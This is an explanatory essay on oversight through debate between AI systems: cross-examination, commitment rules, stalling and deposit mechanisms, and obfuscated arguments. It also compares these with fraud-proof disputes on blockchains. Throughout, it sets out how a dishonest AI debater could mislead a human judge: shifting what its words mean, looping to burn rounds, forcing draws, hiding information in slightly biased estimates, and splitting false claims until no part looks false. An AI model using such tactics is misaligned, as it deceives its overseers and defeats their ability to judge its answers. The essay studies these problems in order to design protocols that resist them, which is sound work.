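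This commitment rule does fairly little harm to honest debaters. When a question really is badly framed, a debater who says so loses only the right to rely on C as worded. The judge can apply the rule by comparing two pieces of text. But if Alice then offers a near-paraphrase of C, the judge has to decide whether the two claims are the same, which could be as hard as resolving the original ambiguity. The team thought that some dishonest strategy might break cross-examination, and expected it to combine evasion with inconsistency.

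### From PSPACE to NEXP

The 2018 theory put ideal debate at PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE because an algorithm with about as much memory as the transcript needs can search all possible debates one after another and work out which side wins. Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a "yes" answer in exponential time given the right evidence, which may itself be exponentially long.

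The argument starts from a computation of 2ⁿ steps. At every step, the state of the computer's memory is longer than everything the judge will read. Alice claims a false final state. She supports it by describing the states at the start, the midpoint and the end, leaving out most of the detail because it won't fit.

Bob can manage the first round. Only one midpoint state follows from the start, and only one midpoint state leads to Alice's final state. Since her final state is wrong, these two midpoints differ in at least one bit. Bob asks her for the value of a bit where they differ and uses her answer to choose which half of the computation to dispute.

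A round later, the states at the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. There may be exponentially many ways to fill in the middle state that fit some version of the first state, and exponentially many that fit some version of the last, but none that fits both. Whatever Bob asks, Alice can answer in a way that keeps many of these possibilities open, and he doesn't have time to ask enough questions to find out which half is wrong. This is the iceberg debate on a larger scale, with "the middle state" in place of "the iceberg".

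Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice from before the debate began. For any bit of any state, one of the two possible values is the copy's more likely answer. (If they are equally likely, Bob can get a quotation for either.) Together, the more likely values form a table that gives a complete state for every step of the computation. Nobody could write this table out, but Alice is bound by it as if she had written it.

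Because the final state is false, the table must contain a step where one state does not lead to the next. Bob knows where it is and disputes whichever half contains it, round after round, until only that step remains. A single step has few enough bits for the judge to read. If Alice gives the values in her table, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If she gives different values, Bob asks copies of the original Alice for a bit she changed. Each copy gives the old value more often than not, so repeating the question will almost certainly produce a contradiction that Bob can quote.

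For a problem in NEXP, Alice's evidence would have to be exponentially long. She can't show it to the judge, but her copies can answer questions about any bit of it. The copies don't know which bits matter, so they can't tailor their answers to the dispute.

The argument works only if Bob knows what is in the table. Barnes and colleagues assume that he does because the debaters are copies of one model, so each knows everything the other knows and can predict how the other's copies will answer, or at least how often they will give each answer. A commenter on the write-up doubted this, arguing that two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own, so neither would know what the other had worked out, even with both puzzles in plain view. One suggested remedy was to let the debaters share their internal computations as well as their trained weights,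 in effect running one model with two outputs.

The 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranks oversight methods by the class of problems they can reach, and lists debate with cross-examination separately from plain debate. The ranking assumes optimal play, and Barnes and Christiano later stressed that the NEXP result, like the PSPACE result, needs debaters with unlimited computing power.

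### Separate copies of debaters with limited power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, keep the separate copies but aim for a much smaller class of problems than NEXP. Their honest debater needs only polynomial time and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. To achieve this, they consider only arguments a person could check by reading them in full, though that might take a very long time.

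In their version of the halving debate, Alice writes out the middle state, so the judge's work still grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. In their version with cross-examination, Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob points to one mistake, so the judge's work depends on the length of a single question put to human judgement, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of steps. In both versions, the number of questions put to human judgement stays constant however long the computation is.

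Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used the term "cross-examination" in a second sense. In their 2026 paper on the judge's reading time, it means the pointing alone, without saved copies. The pointing addresses a different problem from the copies, since it assumes that the written steps already have fixed meanings.

Copies are easy to make when the debaters are language models. The 2023 paper suggests either running several instances of the model or, with fewer resources, asking the same model the question after deleting the earlier debate messages from its input.

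The 2023 protocol also uses copies to handle randomness. In the 2018 version, halving a simulation worked only if Alice had no random outcomes to choose. In the new protocol, she states the probability that the next bit is 1. She then gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, which determines the bit. This result is random if either number is truly random and independent of the other. Because Alice can no longer choose the random outcomes, she can cheat only by misstating the probability, which Bob can challenge.

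A debater can also commit to a position on a vague question by stating a probability. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice leaves a study out of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn because, she says, it has a clear methodological flaw. "Clear" is open to interpretation, so she has to estimate how likely a person is to agree, say three in four. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them agree with her. She can't later say she meant a stricter or looser standard.

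How accurate an estimate must be depends on a constant *K*, which measures how far small errors in individual probabilities can move the final result. If *K* is 1, the judge rejects an estimate only if it seems to be off by 1/600 or more. With the constants in the proof, checking to that precision takes millions of samples, so nobody could run this version with human raters as it stands.

Holland and colleagues show that a debater can exploit even a narrow tolerance. An honest-looking Alice can shade each of her estimates slightly in the same direction without being far enough off in any one answer to lose. The pattern can carry information about something the judge never asked about, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose comparing Alice's answers across a sliding window of rounds to find errors that all lean the same way. This makes more work for the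 judge but leaves the debaters' sampling in each round unchanged. Their guarantee limits only the strategy they studied and does not keep all unwanted information out of the transcript.

### Versions for human players

The OpenAI team ran its debates with people, whom it couldn't copy, so it designed two substitutes.

The first is backtracking. If Alice gives an answer that Bob didn't expect, and he suspects that she has fitted it to the current dispute, the debate returns to the round his question was about. Alice confirms what she means, and they replay the debate from there, with Bob free to attack something else. Once they get through without going back, each has correctly predicted every answer that mattered, which is what saved copies would have achieved. In the worst case, this takes exponentially long. It also relies on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep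 backtracking so that the debate never ends. Barnes and colleagues thought this was acceptable in an experiment meant to imitate a mechanism that would give AI systems the right incentives by other means.

In the second version, Alice and Bob each have a partner, who leaves the room before the debate starts. The debaters may write notes, hidden from the judge, explaining what they mean. If Bob thinks Alice has tailored an answer to suit the dispute, he can challenge it. Alice's partner then reads the debate only up to the statement in question, including the notes, and answers the same question. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Alice's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Bob's team. If Alice has been honest, the two answers should look alike, so Bob's partner should do no better than chance. The team had not tested this method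 when it published the write-up.

Readers soon found problems with it. A blind guess is right half the time, so any debater whose chance of winning has fallen below 50% should issue a challenge, whether or not the opponent has done anything wrong. If Alice expects to win one debate in ten, she could raise her chances to one in two by challenging. Adding a rule that a wrong guess loses the debate doesn't help, since a coin toss still gives her better odds than continuing.

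Suppose instead that the debate continues if the two answers are the same. A challenge then lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate and think about it afresh, so a team might call one just to share information. If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, the dishonest team may use it early so that the honest team can't.

One reader suggested a simpler test, in which nobody has to guess who wrote what. The challenger asks a yes-or-no question, the opponent and the opponent's partner answer separately, and the challenger wins if they disagree. But the same reader saw that Alice could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest partners might easily disagree, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. If each partner is as likely to say yes as no, they disagree half the time, and Alice again has an even chance of winning with a baseless challenge.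 A judge could throw out irrelevant questions, but would have to understand the subject well enough to recognise them.

Dishonest partners could also agree beforehand to say yes to everything. Asking one of them the question in the negative would catch this, as long as they couldn't tell which version they had. Questions that offer only two answers also miss some kinds of dishonesty. Suppose Alice is meant to have a word in mind in a guessing game, and Bob asks about its properties. Whenever he gets close, she switches to another word that fits everything she has said so far, so her answers stay consistent even though she never had a fixed word. Alice and her partner would both say yes if Bob asked whether there was a word, but if he could ask them both to name it, they would give the same one only if Alice had written it down in time.

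Another reader noticed that a partner who could predict how the debate would go might give the convenient answer anyway. The same applies to a saved copy of an AI system. It isn't told which claim Bob will attack, but if it can predict this from the wording of his question or from which claim is weakest, it can change what the claim means in advance. Cross-examination therefore works better when Bob's questions don't reveal his plans.

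Barnes and colleagues were also worried about training AI systems under these rules. A debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent, but needs its own copies to give matching answers, and the opponent is a copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical and teammates lose if they make different moves. A team's opponents can work out whatever move it would naturally settle on and beat it. If the teammates choose at random, they make different moves two times in three. They suspected that cross-examination, stated as a formal game, has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side would gain by switching. Training might then cycle between strategies or produce strange behaviour instead of settling on honesty.

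### Keeping a public record

Philosophers of argument studied how to hold speakers to what they had said long before AI debate. In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin described what he called dialectical systems. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes his definition of such a system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues". Each participant has a commitment store, a list of the statements they are currently bound to, and rules determine how each move changes these lists. For example, the rules may add a statement to everyone's store as soon as one participant makes it, so anyone who disagrees has to deny it explicitly.

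According to Walton, Hamblin viewed commitment as something we infer from what a person says and does in a conversation, not as a state of mind. A commitment store therefore doesn't record beliefs, which suits a judge who can't know what Alice really thought. The store may contain both a statement and its negation, and the contradiction has no consequences until another participant notices it.

A store would catch a debater who calls a claim true in one round and false in another, as some trained AI critics did in 2026. It would do much less against Alice's argument about primes. Her store would contain "there are three primes between 0 and 5" and "there are two primes between 5 and 10", and she stands by both sentences throughout. She changes the meaning of "between", which the store doesn't record. A store would fail in the word-guessing game for a similar reason, because every new answer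 agrees with all the old ones. Bob could demand a definition and have it entered, but only if he thinks of it before Alice learns what he will attack. A saved copy lets him ask afterwards. But a store requires neither copies nor the assumption that the debaters can predict each other, and because it is public, the judge can read it directly.

A record also needs rules for retraction, since people change their minds for good reasons. One of Hamblin's games lets a player withdraw statements by announcing "no commitment" to them, but both players can do this forever. After Alice withdraws a statement, the record still shows that she made it, but Bob can no longer use it as a premise, even if he has built his whole case on it.

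Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe took up this problem in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They distinguish assertions, which a speaker must defend when challenged, from concessions, which a speaker accepts for the sake of the argument. They describe two kinds of persuasive dialogue. In the permissive kind, participants may retract a commitment, but they may then have to give up others that depend on or imply it. In the rigorous kind, they can't take back what they have conceded. Walton and Krabbe allow a rigorous dialogue inside a permissive one, so that two people can settle one point under strict rules and then return to a freer discussion.

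AI debate protocols face the same choice between permissive and rigorous rules. OpenAI's 2019 rules were fairly permissive, since a debater could accept a correction to a careless claim and continue with the improved version. Li and colleagues' commitment rule is rigorous, since a single mismatch between verdicts loses the debate. Rigorous rules leave less room for commitment shifts but penalize honest slips as severely as dishonest ones. Permissive rules let an honest debater repair a mistake, but they also let a dishonest one present each shift of meaning as a repair. Requiring debaters who retract a claim to give up whatever rested on it would remove much of what a dishonest debater gains from these shifts. If Alice says that by "the iceberg" she meant only the ice, she keeps the claim that its displacement increases, but she has to withdraw the claim that the water spills over.

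Language models can now keep such records. *Elenchus* (2026) describes a system in which a model plays the opponent in a dialogue based on the medieval *obligationes*, formal exercises in which one scholar had to answer another's questions without contradicting himself. The model logs the user's commitments and denials, and any tensions between them, on a shared board made of GitHub issues, which programmers use to track software faults. In the medieval exercise the opponent chose the proposition to be defended, but here users state their own views and the model helps make them consistent rather than trying to defeat the user. This assumes that the user wants to find the contradictions, whereas a debater trained to win would have an incentive to word its entries so that none appeared.

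## Playing for time: repeated questions, payments, clocks and deposits

A debater can keep every claim exact and consistent and still stop a debate from making progress. Barnes and Christiano call one way of doing this looping. In one version of OpenAI's rules, each debater proposed a claim for the next round, and one of the two was picked at random. The dishonest debater could propose the same question every time. Whenever it was picked, the debate used up a round without getting closer to anything the judge could check.

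Alice, the dishonest debater, has good reason to repeat a disputed question instead of moving to a part where she is right. Bob would agree with her about that part, leaving nothing there to debate.

### What a coin toss costs

Suppose Alice's false calculation has 32 steps, so Bob needs five rounds of halving to find the bad step. A fair coin flip determines who controls each round, and Alice uses her rounds to reopen the claim already under discussion. Bob then has a 36% chance of getting his five rounds within the first eight, and a 62% chance within the first ten. To be 95% sure of getting all five, he needs a depth budget of 16 rounds.

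Alice can do more damage if the rules let her go back to a claim the debate has moved on from. If each of her turns returns the debate to the full calculation, Bob has to win the toss five times in a row.

| Depth budget | Bob's chance if Alice reopens the current claim | Bob's chance if Alice returns to the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 3% | 3% |
| 8 rounds | 36% | 8% |
| 10 rounds | 62% | 11% |
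| 16 rounds | 96% | 20% |

If rounds are unlimited, Bob needs an average of ten when Alice only reopens the current claim, and 62 when she returns to the start. For a calculation of a million steps, which takes 20 rounds of halving, the averages rise to 40 and about 2.1 million rounds. Banning returns to earlier claims therefore prevents most of the harm, and protocols whose levels count down to zero already include this ban.

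### Paying to choose the branch

Barnes and Christiano address looping with what they call a recursion payment. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are willing, one is picked at random to choose. If neither is willing, the debate ends, and whoever won the last round wins the debate.

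Whether the charge deters Alice from looping depends on what she gains from delay. In a debate with no limit on rounds, she gains nothing, because Bob keeps choosing branches despite the charge until he reaches the bad step, and every loop lowers her score. With a depth budget, she can win by using up the rounds, so the charge deters her only if the budget is long enough. Suppose a win is worth one point, whoever chooses a branch loses 0.05 points, and the judge sides with Alice if the rounds run out before Bob reaches the bad step. In eight rounds, Alice needs four loops to stop him. She manages this 64% of the time and never loses more than 0.20 points, so looping is worthwhile. In 16 rounds, she needs 12 loops. She succeeds only 4% of the time and loops about five times on average, losing about 0.25 points, so looping is no longer worthwhile.

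Bob also loses 0.25 from his score for his five choices, whether or not Alice loops. If the judge would side with him 70% of the time on the whole calculation and 95% of the time after seeing the single bad step, the improvement only just offsets this loss. If the judge would already side with him 80% of the time on the whole calculation, he scores better by letting the debate end early. Training would then teach honest debaters to stop zooming whenever the judge favors them, and the verdict would rest on the judge's impression of a large claim, which recursion was meant to replace.

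Deeper debates make this worse. At 0.05 points a round, the payments over the 20 rounds for a million-step calculation would add up to a full point, as much as a win is worth. The payment therefore has to shrink as debates get deeper, while the depth budget has to leave Bob plenty of spare rounds. Barnes and Christiano don't suggest a size for the payment or report any comparison of debates with and without it.

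### Playing for a draw

A debater who expects to lose may also try for a draw. The OpenAI team worried in 2019 that a dishonest debater could force a draw by delaying or confusing the debate, and that cross-examination might create new ways to do this. If a draw gives each side half a point, a debater with a 10% chance of winning can raise its expected score from 0.1 to 0.5 by forcing one.

Awarding every unfinished debate to the same side gives that side a reason to stall. Alice can stall to protect a false claim if the rule favors the side making the claim, and a dishonest challenger can stall to defeat a true one if it favors the challenger. Penalizing whichever side caused the delay would be fairer, but the judge would have to work out which side that was.

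A debater can similarly abuse backtracking, the version of cross-examination for human debaters, by claiming to be surprised by every answer. Barnes and Christiano wanted to reward debaters for explaining their intentions clearly at the start, so that genuine surprises would be rare. Limiting how often debaters can backtrack would also stop the abuse, but an honest debater who had reached the limit could not backtrack to fix the next misunderstanding.

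### Legal moves that lead nowhere

Computer scientists who study argument encountered this problem well before AI debate. Paul Dunne's *Prevarication in dispute protocols* (2003) concerns participants who prolong a formal dispute using only moves that its rules allow. The danger is greatest where a party loses only by running out of moves, because anyone who can always find something more to say can never lose. Prakken's *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* treats disputes as games of this kind.

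Researchers therefore try to prove that dialogues under a given protocol must end. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud did this in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* for protocols in which software agents trade arguments. When the number of possible arguments is finite, banning repetition is an easy way to guarantee an end. If there are 1,000 possible arguments and each side may use each one only once, the dispute ends within 2,000 moves. A debater can still stall by going through all 1,000.

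In ordinary language, the number of possible arguments is not finite. After saying "the calculation ends at 75", Alice can say "the last step gives 75" or "75 is where the calculation finishes". To enforce the ban on repetition, a judge has to decide whether two sentences make the same claim. The rule against relying on a claim that a debater had refused to affirm had the same weakness. Bob may also need to repeat himself. In the 2019 debate about ice of uneven density, his question went unanswered, and a strict ban would have stopped him from asking it again.

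New information can also justify a repeated move. Prakken found that some protocols work well with a fixed body of information but become unsound or unfair when participants can add to it during the dispute. Debaters add information all the time, so an objection that failed in round two may be a good one in round five.

Another approach is to restrict what each move can reply to. In the framework of Prakken (2005), every move must attack or surrender to an earlier move by the other side, and a protocol can be more or less strict about keeping to the subject. Alice could no longer respond to an objection with an unrelated question. She could still attack the same statement of Bob's repeatedly, unless a stricter rule allowed only replies that change which side is ahead.

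Strictness also has a drawback, because putting off a reply can save time. Suppose Olga says that Paul's car is unsafe and Paul rebuts her reason. She gives another reason instead of answering the rebuttal. If Paul can't rebut her new reason, they never need to return to the old one. A rule that made Olga answer at once would have lengthened the dispute.

### Halving a computation with money at stake

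Some real systems use recursive disputes to protect large sums of money. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Each computer repeats every calculation, so calculating on Ethereum is expensive. Systems called optimistic rollups, such as Arbitrum and Optimism, therefore process transactions elsewhere and post only the result, which becomes final unless someone disputes it within a set period. An attacker who got a false result accepted might be able to steal everything that users had moved into the rollup. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) puts the amount at about $10 billion for Arbitrum.

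The two sides narrow a dispute over a result by the same halving as in the dispute over Alice's calculation, but they compare states of the computer instead of numbers. A program on Ethereum acts as judge and checks the one step that remains. The procedure comes from refereed delegation, which the cryptographer Ran Canetti and others developed for a user with a weak computer who hands a calculation to several stronger computers without knowing which of them is honest.

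Because the format is fixed, Alice has few ways to waste a round. She must post a state for a particular step, and that step's number determines both halves. She can't offer fifty parts, restate the whole claim as one of its own parts or say that a step is "roughly right". The number of rounds is therefore known in advance. In Arbitrum's original system, players could also divide a stretch into more than two parts. With 32 parts a round, a computation that takes 55 rounds of halving takes 11.

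The remaining stalling tactic is silence. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) point out in *Dave* that without deadlines an attacker could stall a dispute forever. But a player may also be silent because an attacker is keeping their messages off the blockchain, for example by bribing the people who assemble its blocks. The judge cannot tell these cases apart, just as the judges in 2019 could not tell a confused debater from one who was pretending. Designers therefore assume a limit on how long an attacker can block honest messages, usually about a week in total for Ethereum.

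If every move had its own deadline, each deadline would have to allow for that whole week, since the attacker might use it all at once. A dispute with 50 moves could then last about 25 weeks by Nehab and colleagues' formula. A chess clock gives each side one allowance for the whole dispute, which runs only on that side's turn. An allowance of a week plus a few hours is enough for an honest player, and the dispute ends in little more than two weeks even if both sides use all their time.

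Nearly all of this time allows for interference. A week on Ethereum contains about 50,000 blocks, and *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* estimates that an honest party needs to get at most about 60 messages included during a dispute in Arbitrum's current system.

### Losing on purpose

A clock limits how long one dispute can last, but an attacker can start many disputes. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a delay attack on Arbitrum's original system, in which each participant could take part in only one dispute at a time. The attacker enters with *N* identities, one backing a false result and the others backing the true one. The identity backing the false result disputes the others one at a time, and each of them loses as slowly as possible while honest participants wait. The attack costs *N* deposits and causes a delay of roughly 2*N* challenge periods, so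 ten identities and a one-week period give a delay of about 20 weeks. Arbitrum responded by admitting only a selected group of well-known participants.

The confederates could lose because their claims covered only the final state, so an identity could back the right result and then give wrong values for intermediate states. BoLD, the protocol that replaced the original system, requires each participant to commit to every intermediate state at the outset. The commitment uses hashes, which are short codes computed from longer data so that nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same code. Alice computes a hash of the state after each step, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. Every midpoint she posts later must come with a proof that it matches that hash.

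In the eight-step calculation, such a commitment would bind Alice to 9 as the value after step 6 before Bob chose a branch, so she could not say later that she had rounded 8.75. Cross-examination uses saved copies for the same purpose. A rollup can use a written commitment instead, because its computers have to run the computation anyway.

The commitment also means that it doesn't matter who defends a claim. Anyone can continue from a correct commitment, and a confederate who posts one can't lose by misdescribing it. Nehab and colleagues write that such commitments "reveal lies instead of just liars". Honest participants in BoLD can therefore build on one another's moves without trusting each other, and disputes about many false results can run at the same time. The dispute ends within two challenge periods, however many false results there are.

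Committing to every state takes a lot of computation, so BoLD does it in stages. For a computation of 2⁵⁵ steps, Alvarez and colleagues describe a two-level version in which participants first hash about a billion states, one every 34 million steps. Once the dispute has narrowed to one interval, they commit to every state inside it. Arbitrum's version uses three levels. Working in stages reduces the computation, but each level needs its own deposits, so honest participants may have to put up more money.

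Arbitrum introduced BoLD on its two public networks on 12 February 2025. A result is open to dispute for seven days, and a dispute may take seven more, so a last-minute challenge can delay the result by about two weeks.

### Deposits and the cost of being honest

In a resource-exhaustion attack, an attacker who can't win a dispute may still be able to make honest participants run out of money. Alvarez and colleagues distinguish three resources an honest side might run out of: deposits, fees for posting moves, and computing power. Each false claim costs the attacker a deposit, but an honest participant has to answer it. The honest side gets its money back if it can afford to stay in the dispute until it wins.

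Optimism relies heavily on deposits. Optimism's *Fault proofs reference* gives these standard settings, which individual networks can change:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Depth at which the judge checks a single step | 73 |
| Clock for each side | 3.5 days |
| Minimum time to reply when a clock has nearly run out | 3 hours, with longer allowances before two demanding stages |
| Deposit for one move | 0.08 ether at the top, rising to 60 ether at the deepest level |
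| Total deposits for a full-depth dispute | about 691 ether |

The deposit rises by about 9.5% with each level, so the last four levels account for roughly 210 of the 691 ether. This makes each further move more expensive for honest players as well as stallers, and the two sides have to post about 361 and 330 ether. The actual fees are much smaller, at about 1.3 ether for one line of dispute in a single-level version of BoLD, according to a calculation on Arbitrum's *Fraud Proof Protocols* forum page. Most of the money an honest player needs is therefore tied up for a while rather than spent.

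The rules have to send deposits to the right people. Optimism's *Honest Challenger (Fault Dispute Game)* specification says that an honest challenger should get back the deposit for every claim it posts and receive the deposit of the claim it countered. Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* specification describes an exception, in which certain "freeloader" moves leave the verdict correct but send deposits to the wrong party. A player can therefore profit from these moves, and the honest player may go unpaid for the work.

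How much an honest side needs depends on how it meets a crowd of false claims. Answering them all at once keeps the dispute short but takes money and computing power for every claim. Answering them one after another is cheap at any given moment but slow. Dave, a protocol from the company Cartesi, puts the claims through a kind of tournament, in which each claim faces only a few others at a time. Nehab and colleagues compare the three designs:

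| Protocol | Resources the honest side needs | What a larger attack does |
|---|---|---|
| BoLD | At least 13.4% of what the attacker is willing to lose | Raises the honest side's costs, but not the time limit |
| Optimism | At least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose | Raises the honest side's costs |
| Dave | An amount that grows with the logarithm of the attacker's losses | Lengthens the dispute slightly |

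Alvarez and colleagues, who designed BoLD, judge the trade-off differently from Nehab and colleagues, who designed Dave. Alvarez and colleagues say that realistic settings can make an attack on BoLD cost ten times as much as the defence. They also calculated that fewer than 80 deposits could keep disputes going for 16 weeks in a two-level version of Cartesi's earlier protocol. Dave fixes much of this delay. Nehab and colleagues calculate that, with claims in groups of eight and no blocked messages, its longest possible dispute grows from 17 days with 16 false claims to 29 days with more than four billion.

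Dave also distinguishes honest silence from stalling, without requiring honest participants to explain individual delays. A claim that runs out of time loses the round but stays in the dispute, and the protocol counts its losses. With a grace period of 24 hours a round, an attacker who can block messages for a week can make an honest claim miss at most seven deadlines. A claim that keeps missing deadlines past that limit must belong to a staller, and the protocol removes it.

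*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) reduces the burden on honest participants by requiring deposits only once a dispute begins. Its guarantees assume that no delay attack lasts as long as the deadline. Arbitrum's guarantee also depends on honest parties taking part and being able to afford the costs. By default, new Optimism networks start with a version in which only one designated proposer and one designated challenger can make moves in a dispute.

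### What carries over to arguments

A separate clock for each side would be the easiest blockchain defence to use in an AI debate. The rules could give Alice and Bob five choices of branch each, instead of tossing a coin for ten rounds. Alice's loops would use up her own choices, and Bob would be certain to get his five useful rounds, instead of having a 62% chance. This works only if Alice can't return to earlier claims, since otherwise she could save a choice and use it to undo Bob's progress. A debate between AI systems also doesn't need a week-long allowance for blocked messages. It is difficult to decide how many choices to give each side, because the number of useful rounds in an argument isn't known beforehand.

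The fixed format is harder to copy for arguments. A computation has numbered steps and an agreed rule for getting from each state to the next, so a program can find the midpoint, and the two halves always add up to the whole. An argument about why the water level stays the same when an iceberg melts has no such midpoint. A rule can require two parts in every round, but a judge may not be able to tell whether either part is easier to check than the original claim. Alice can stall without repeating a sentence by offering one trivial part and one that contains almost all the difficulty.

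A hash commits Alice to her words but not to a particular meaning, which is also the weakness of Hamblin's commitment store. She would also have to write the whole argument in advance, and recursion is meant for arguments too long to write out in full.

The blockchain protocols also assume that an honest participant can run the disputed program. Bob compares his own states with Alice's and sees where they first differ, so he never has to guess which half to dispute. In a debate about physics, he may be sure that her conclusion is wrong without knowing which part of her argument is at fault. However, as *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out, disputes on a rollup protect nobody unless at least one honest participant is watching and willing to object, whereas an AI debate always has an appointed opponent.

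Deposits would be better for an honest debater than recursion payments, because a debater who wins gets the deposit back. But refunds make looping cheaper if running out of rounds favours the staller. In the eight-round example, Alice would recover her payments in the 64% of debates in which she stopped Bob. Deposits therefore need a rule that makes the staller lose, such as a clock for each side. They also need a judge who is nearly always right. Ethereum checks a single step of computation without error, so an honest player who can afford to continue does not risk the deposit. If a human judge got one leaf claim in ten wrong, an honest debater would lose its deposits in one debate in ten. If deposits rose as steeply as Optimism's, the largest would be at stake in the final rounds, so debaters would have a reason to stop before they reached a claim the judge could check.

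## Splitting a false claim until no part looks false: the argument trees of 2020 and prover–estimator debate

Clocks and deposits help Bob only if he knows which branch to choose. Alice can keep him from knowing by splitting a false claim so that one part is false but neither debater can tell which. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem and wrote in 2020 that they had no fix for it.

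An obfuscated argument is subclaim proliferation without the padding. When Alice added "7 is odd" to her calculation, the judge could dismiss it as irrelevant. In an obfuscated argument, every part is relevant and precise, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. Alice doesn't need many parts in any one round, because splitting each claim in two produces 1,024 leaves after ten rounds.

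### A recipe with even odds

Alice has to defend an answer, so she looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough to support her answer if the judge assumes it. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true, or the judge has let her assume so many substantial falsehoods that she can easily defend one more.

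The even odds keep Bob from knowing where to attack. If the subclaim were obviously false, he would dispute it, and if it were obviously true, he would dispute the step from it to the answer.

Barnes and Christiano work this out exactly in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a claim F, which both debaters know is false. She picks a claim A that has an even chance of being true as far as either of them knows, and offers two parts:

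- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F, meaning "if A, then F"

An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. So if A is true, part 2 is false, and if A is false, part 1 is false. Exactly one part is false, but Bob doesn't know which.

To defend part 1, Alice picks another claim with even odds, B. To defend part 2, she picks a third, C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
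- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

This awkward-looking form ensures that a true claim splits into two true parts and a false claim into one true part and one false part. If Alice instead supported A with "B" and "B ⇒ A", she might introduce a second flaw, because A could be true while B was false.

| A | B | C | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |
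| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |

Each row has a probability of one in four. Alice can keep splitting as long as she likes, and after *n* rounds exactly one of 2ⁿ leaves is false. At a depth of ten, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf by guessing, and he would need about 710 debates for an even chance of reaching it at least once. At a depth of twenty, his chance in a single debate is about one in a million.

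Bob can be certain that F is false, and even prove that one of the leaves must be false, but still can't win by zooming in on individual leaves. At almost every leaf, Alice correctly says that the claim is true, while Bob can honestly say only that it is true with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024.

The tactic depends on claims that neither debater can settle. If Bob could find out whether A was true, he would know which half to dispute. Alice couldn't have used the tactic in the eight-step calculation because Bob could redo the arithmetic.

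### A number with hidden factors

A more concrete example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Bob says the number is composite. He supports this with a quick test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors, and a proof that the test works. The proof has two steps: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right.

Alice says the number is prime. She picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none between X and itself. She chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be true. Bob knows at least one is false, but if he could reliably tell which, round after round, he could find the factors. The RSA cipher is secure only because factoring is too hard.

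Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's proof: one of his two steps must be wrong, though she can't tell which. At each leaf of either argument, one side says the claim is true and the other says it has a small chance of being false. The judge could tell the two arguments apart by checking enough leaves, but recursion was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that checking his proof is much easier than finding factors. A failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence for his proof but poor evidence for Alice's search. They considered their physics examples harder because the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike.

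### The physics trees

The OpenAI team drew argument trees for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each tree, the dishonest answer is supported by dishonest answers to smaller questions. The team saw no easy way to find the flaw without reading every node. At the early branches, where Bob makes his most important choices, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they studied.

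For comparison, they drew partial trees for honest arguments. Each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in the leaf claim, which the team thought was probably too much to ask.

Small disagreements add up in an argument that needs every part to be true. If 30 independent parts each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are is only 29%. A dishonest opponent can therefore reject the conclusion by lowering the probability of each part by a few percentage points. To catch this, the judge would have to notice a difference of four percentage points on one narrow claim about physics.

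The honest tree for a question called "Three bergs" had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf. The tree's author expected the honest debater to lose if the debate ended at one of the nodes. To fix this, the honest debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

The evidence is a handful of argument trees written by people who knew what they were trying to show. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically. The same reader noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball example were those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. A better physicist might have done more than spread the doubt evenly. Barnes and Christiano also found the tactic in free-text debates,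 but it was less clear that dishonest debaters needed it there, since they could still dodge or be vague.

### Why honest arguments look the same

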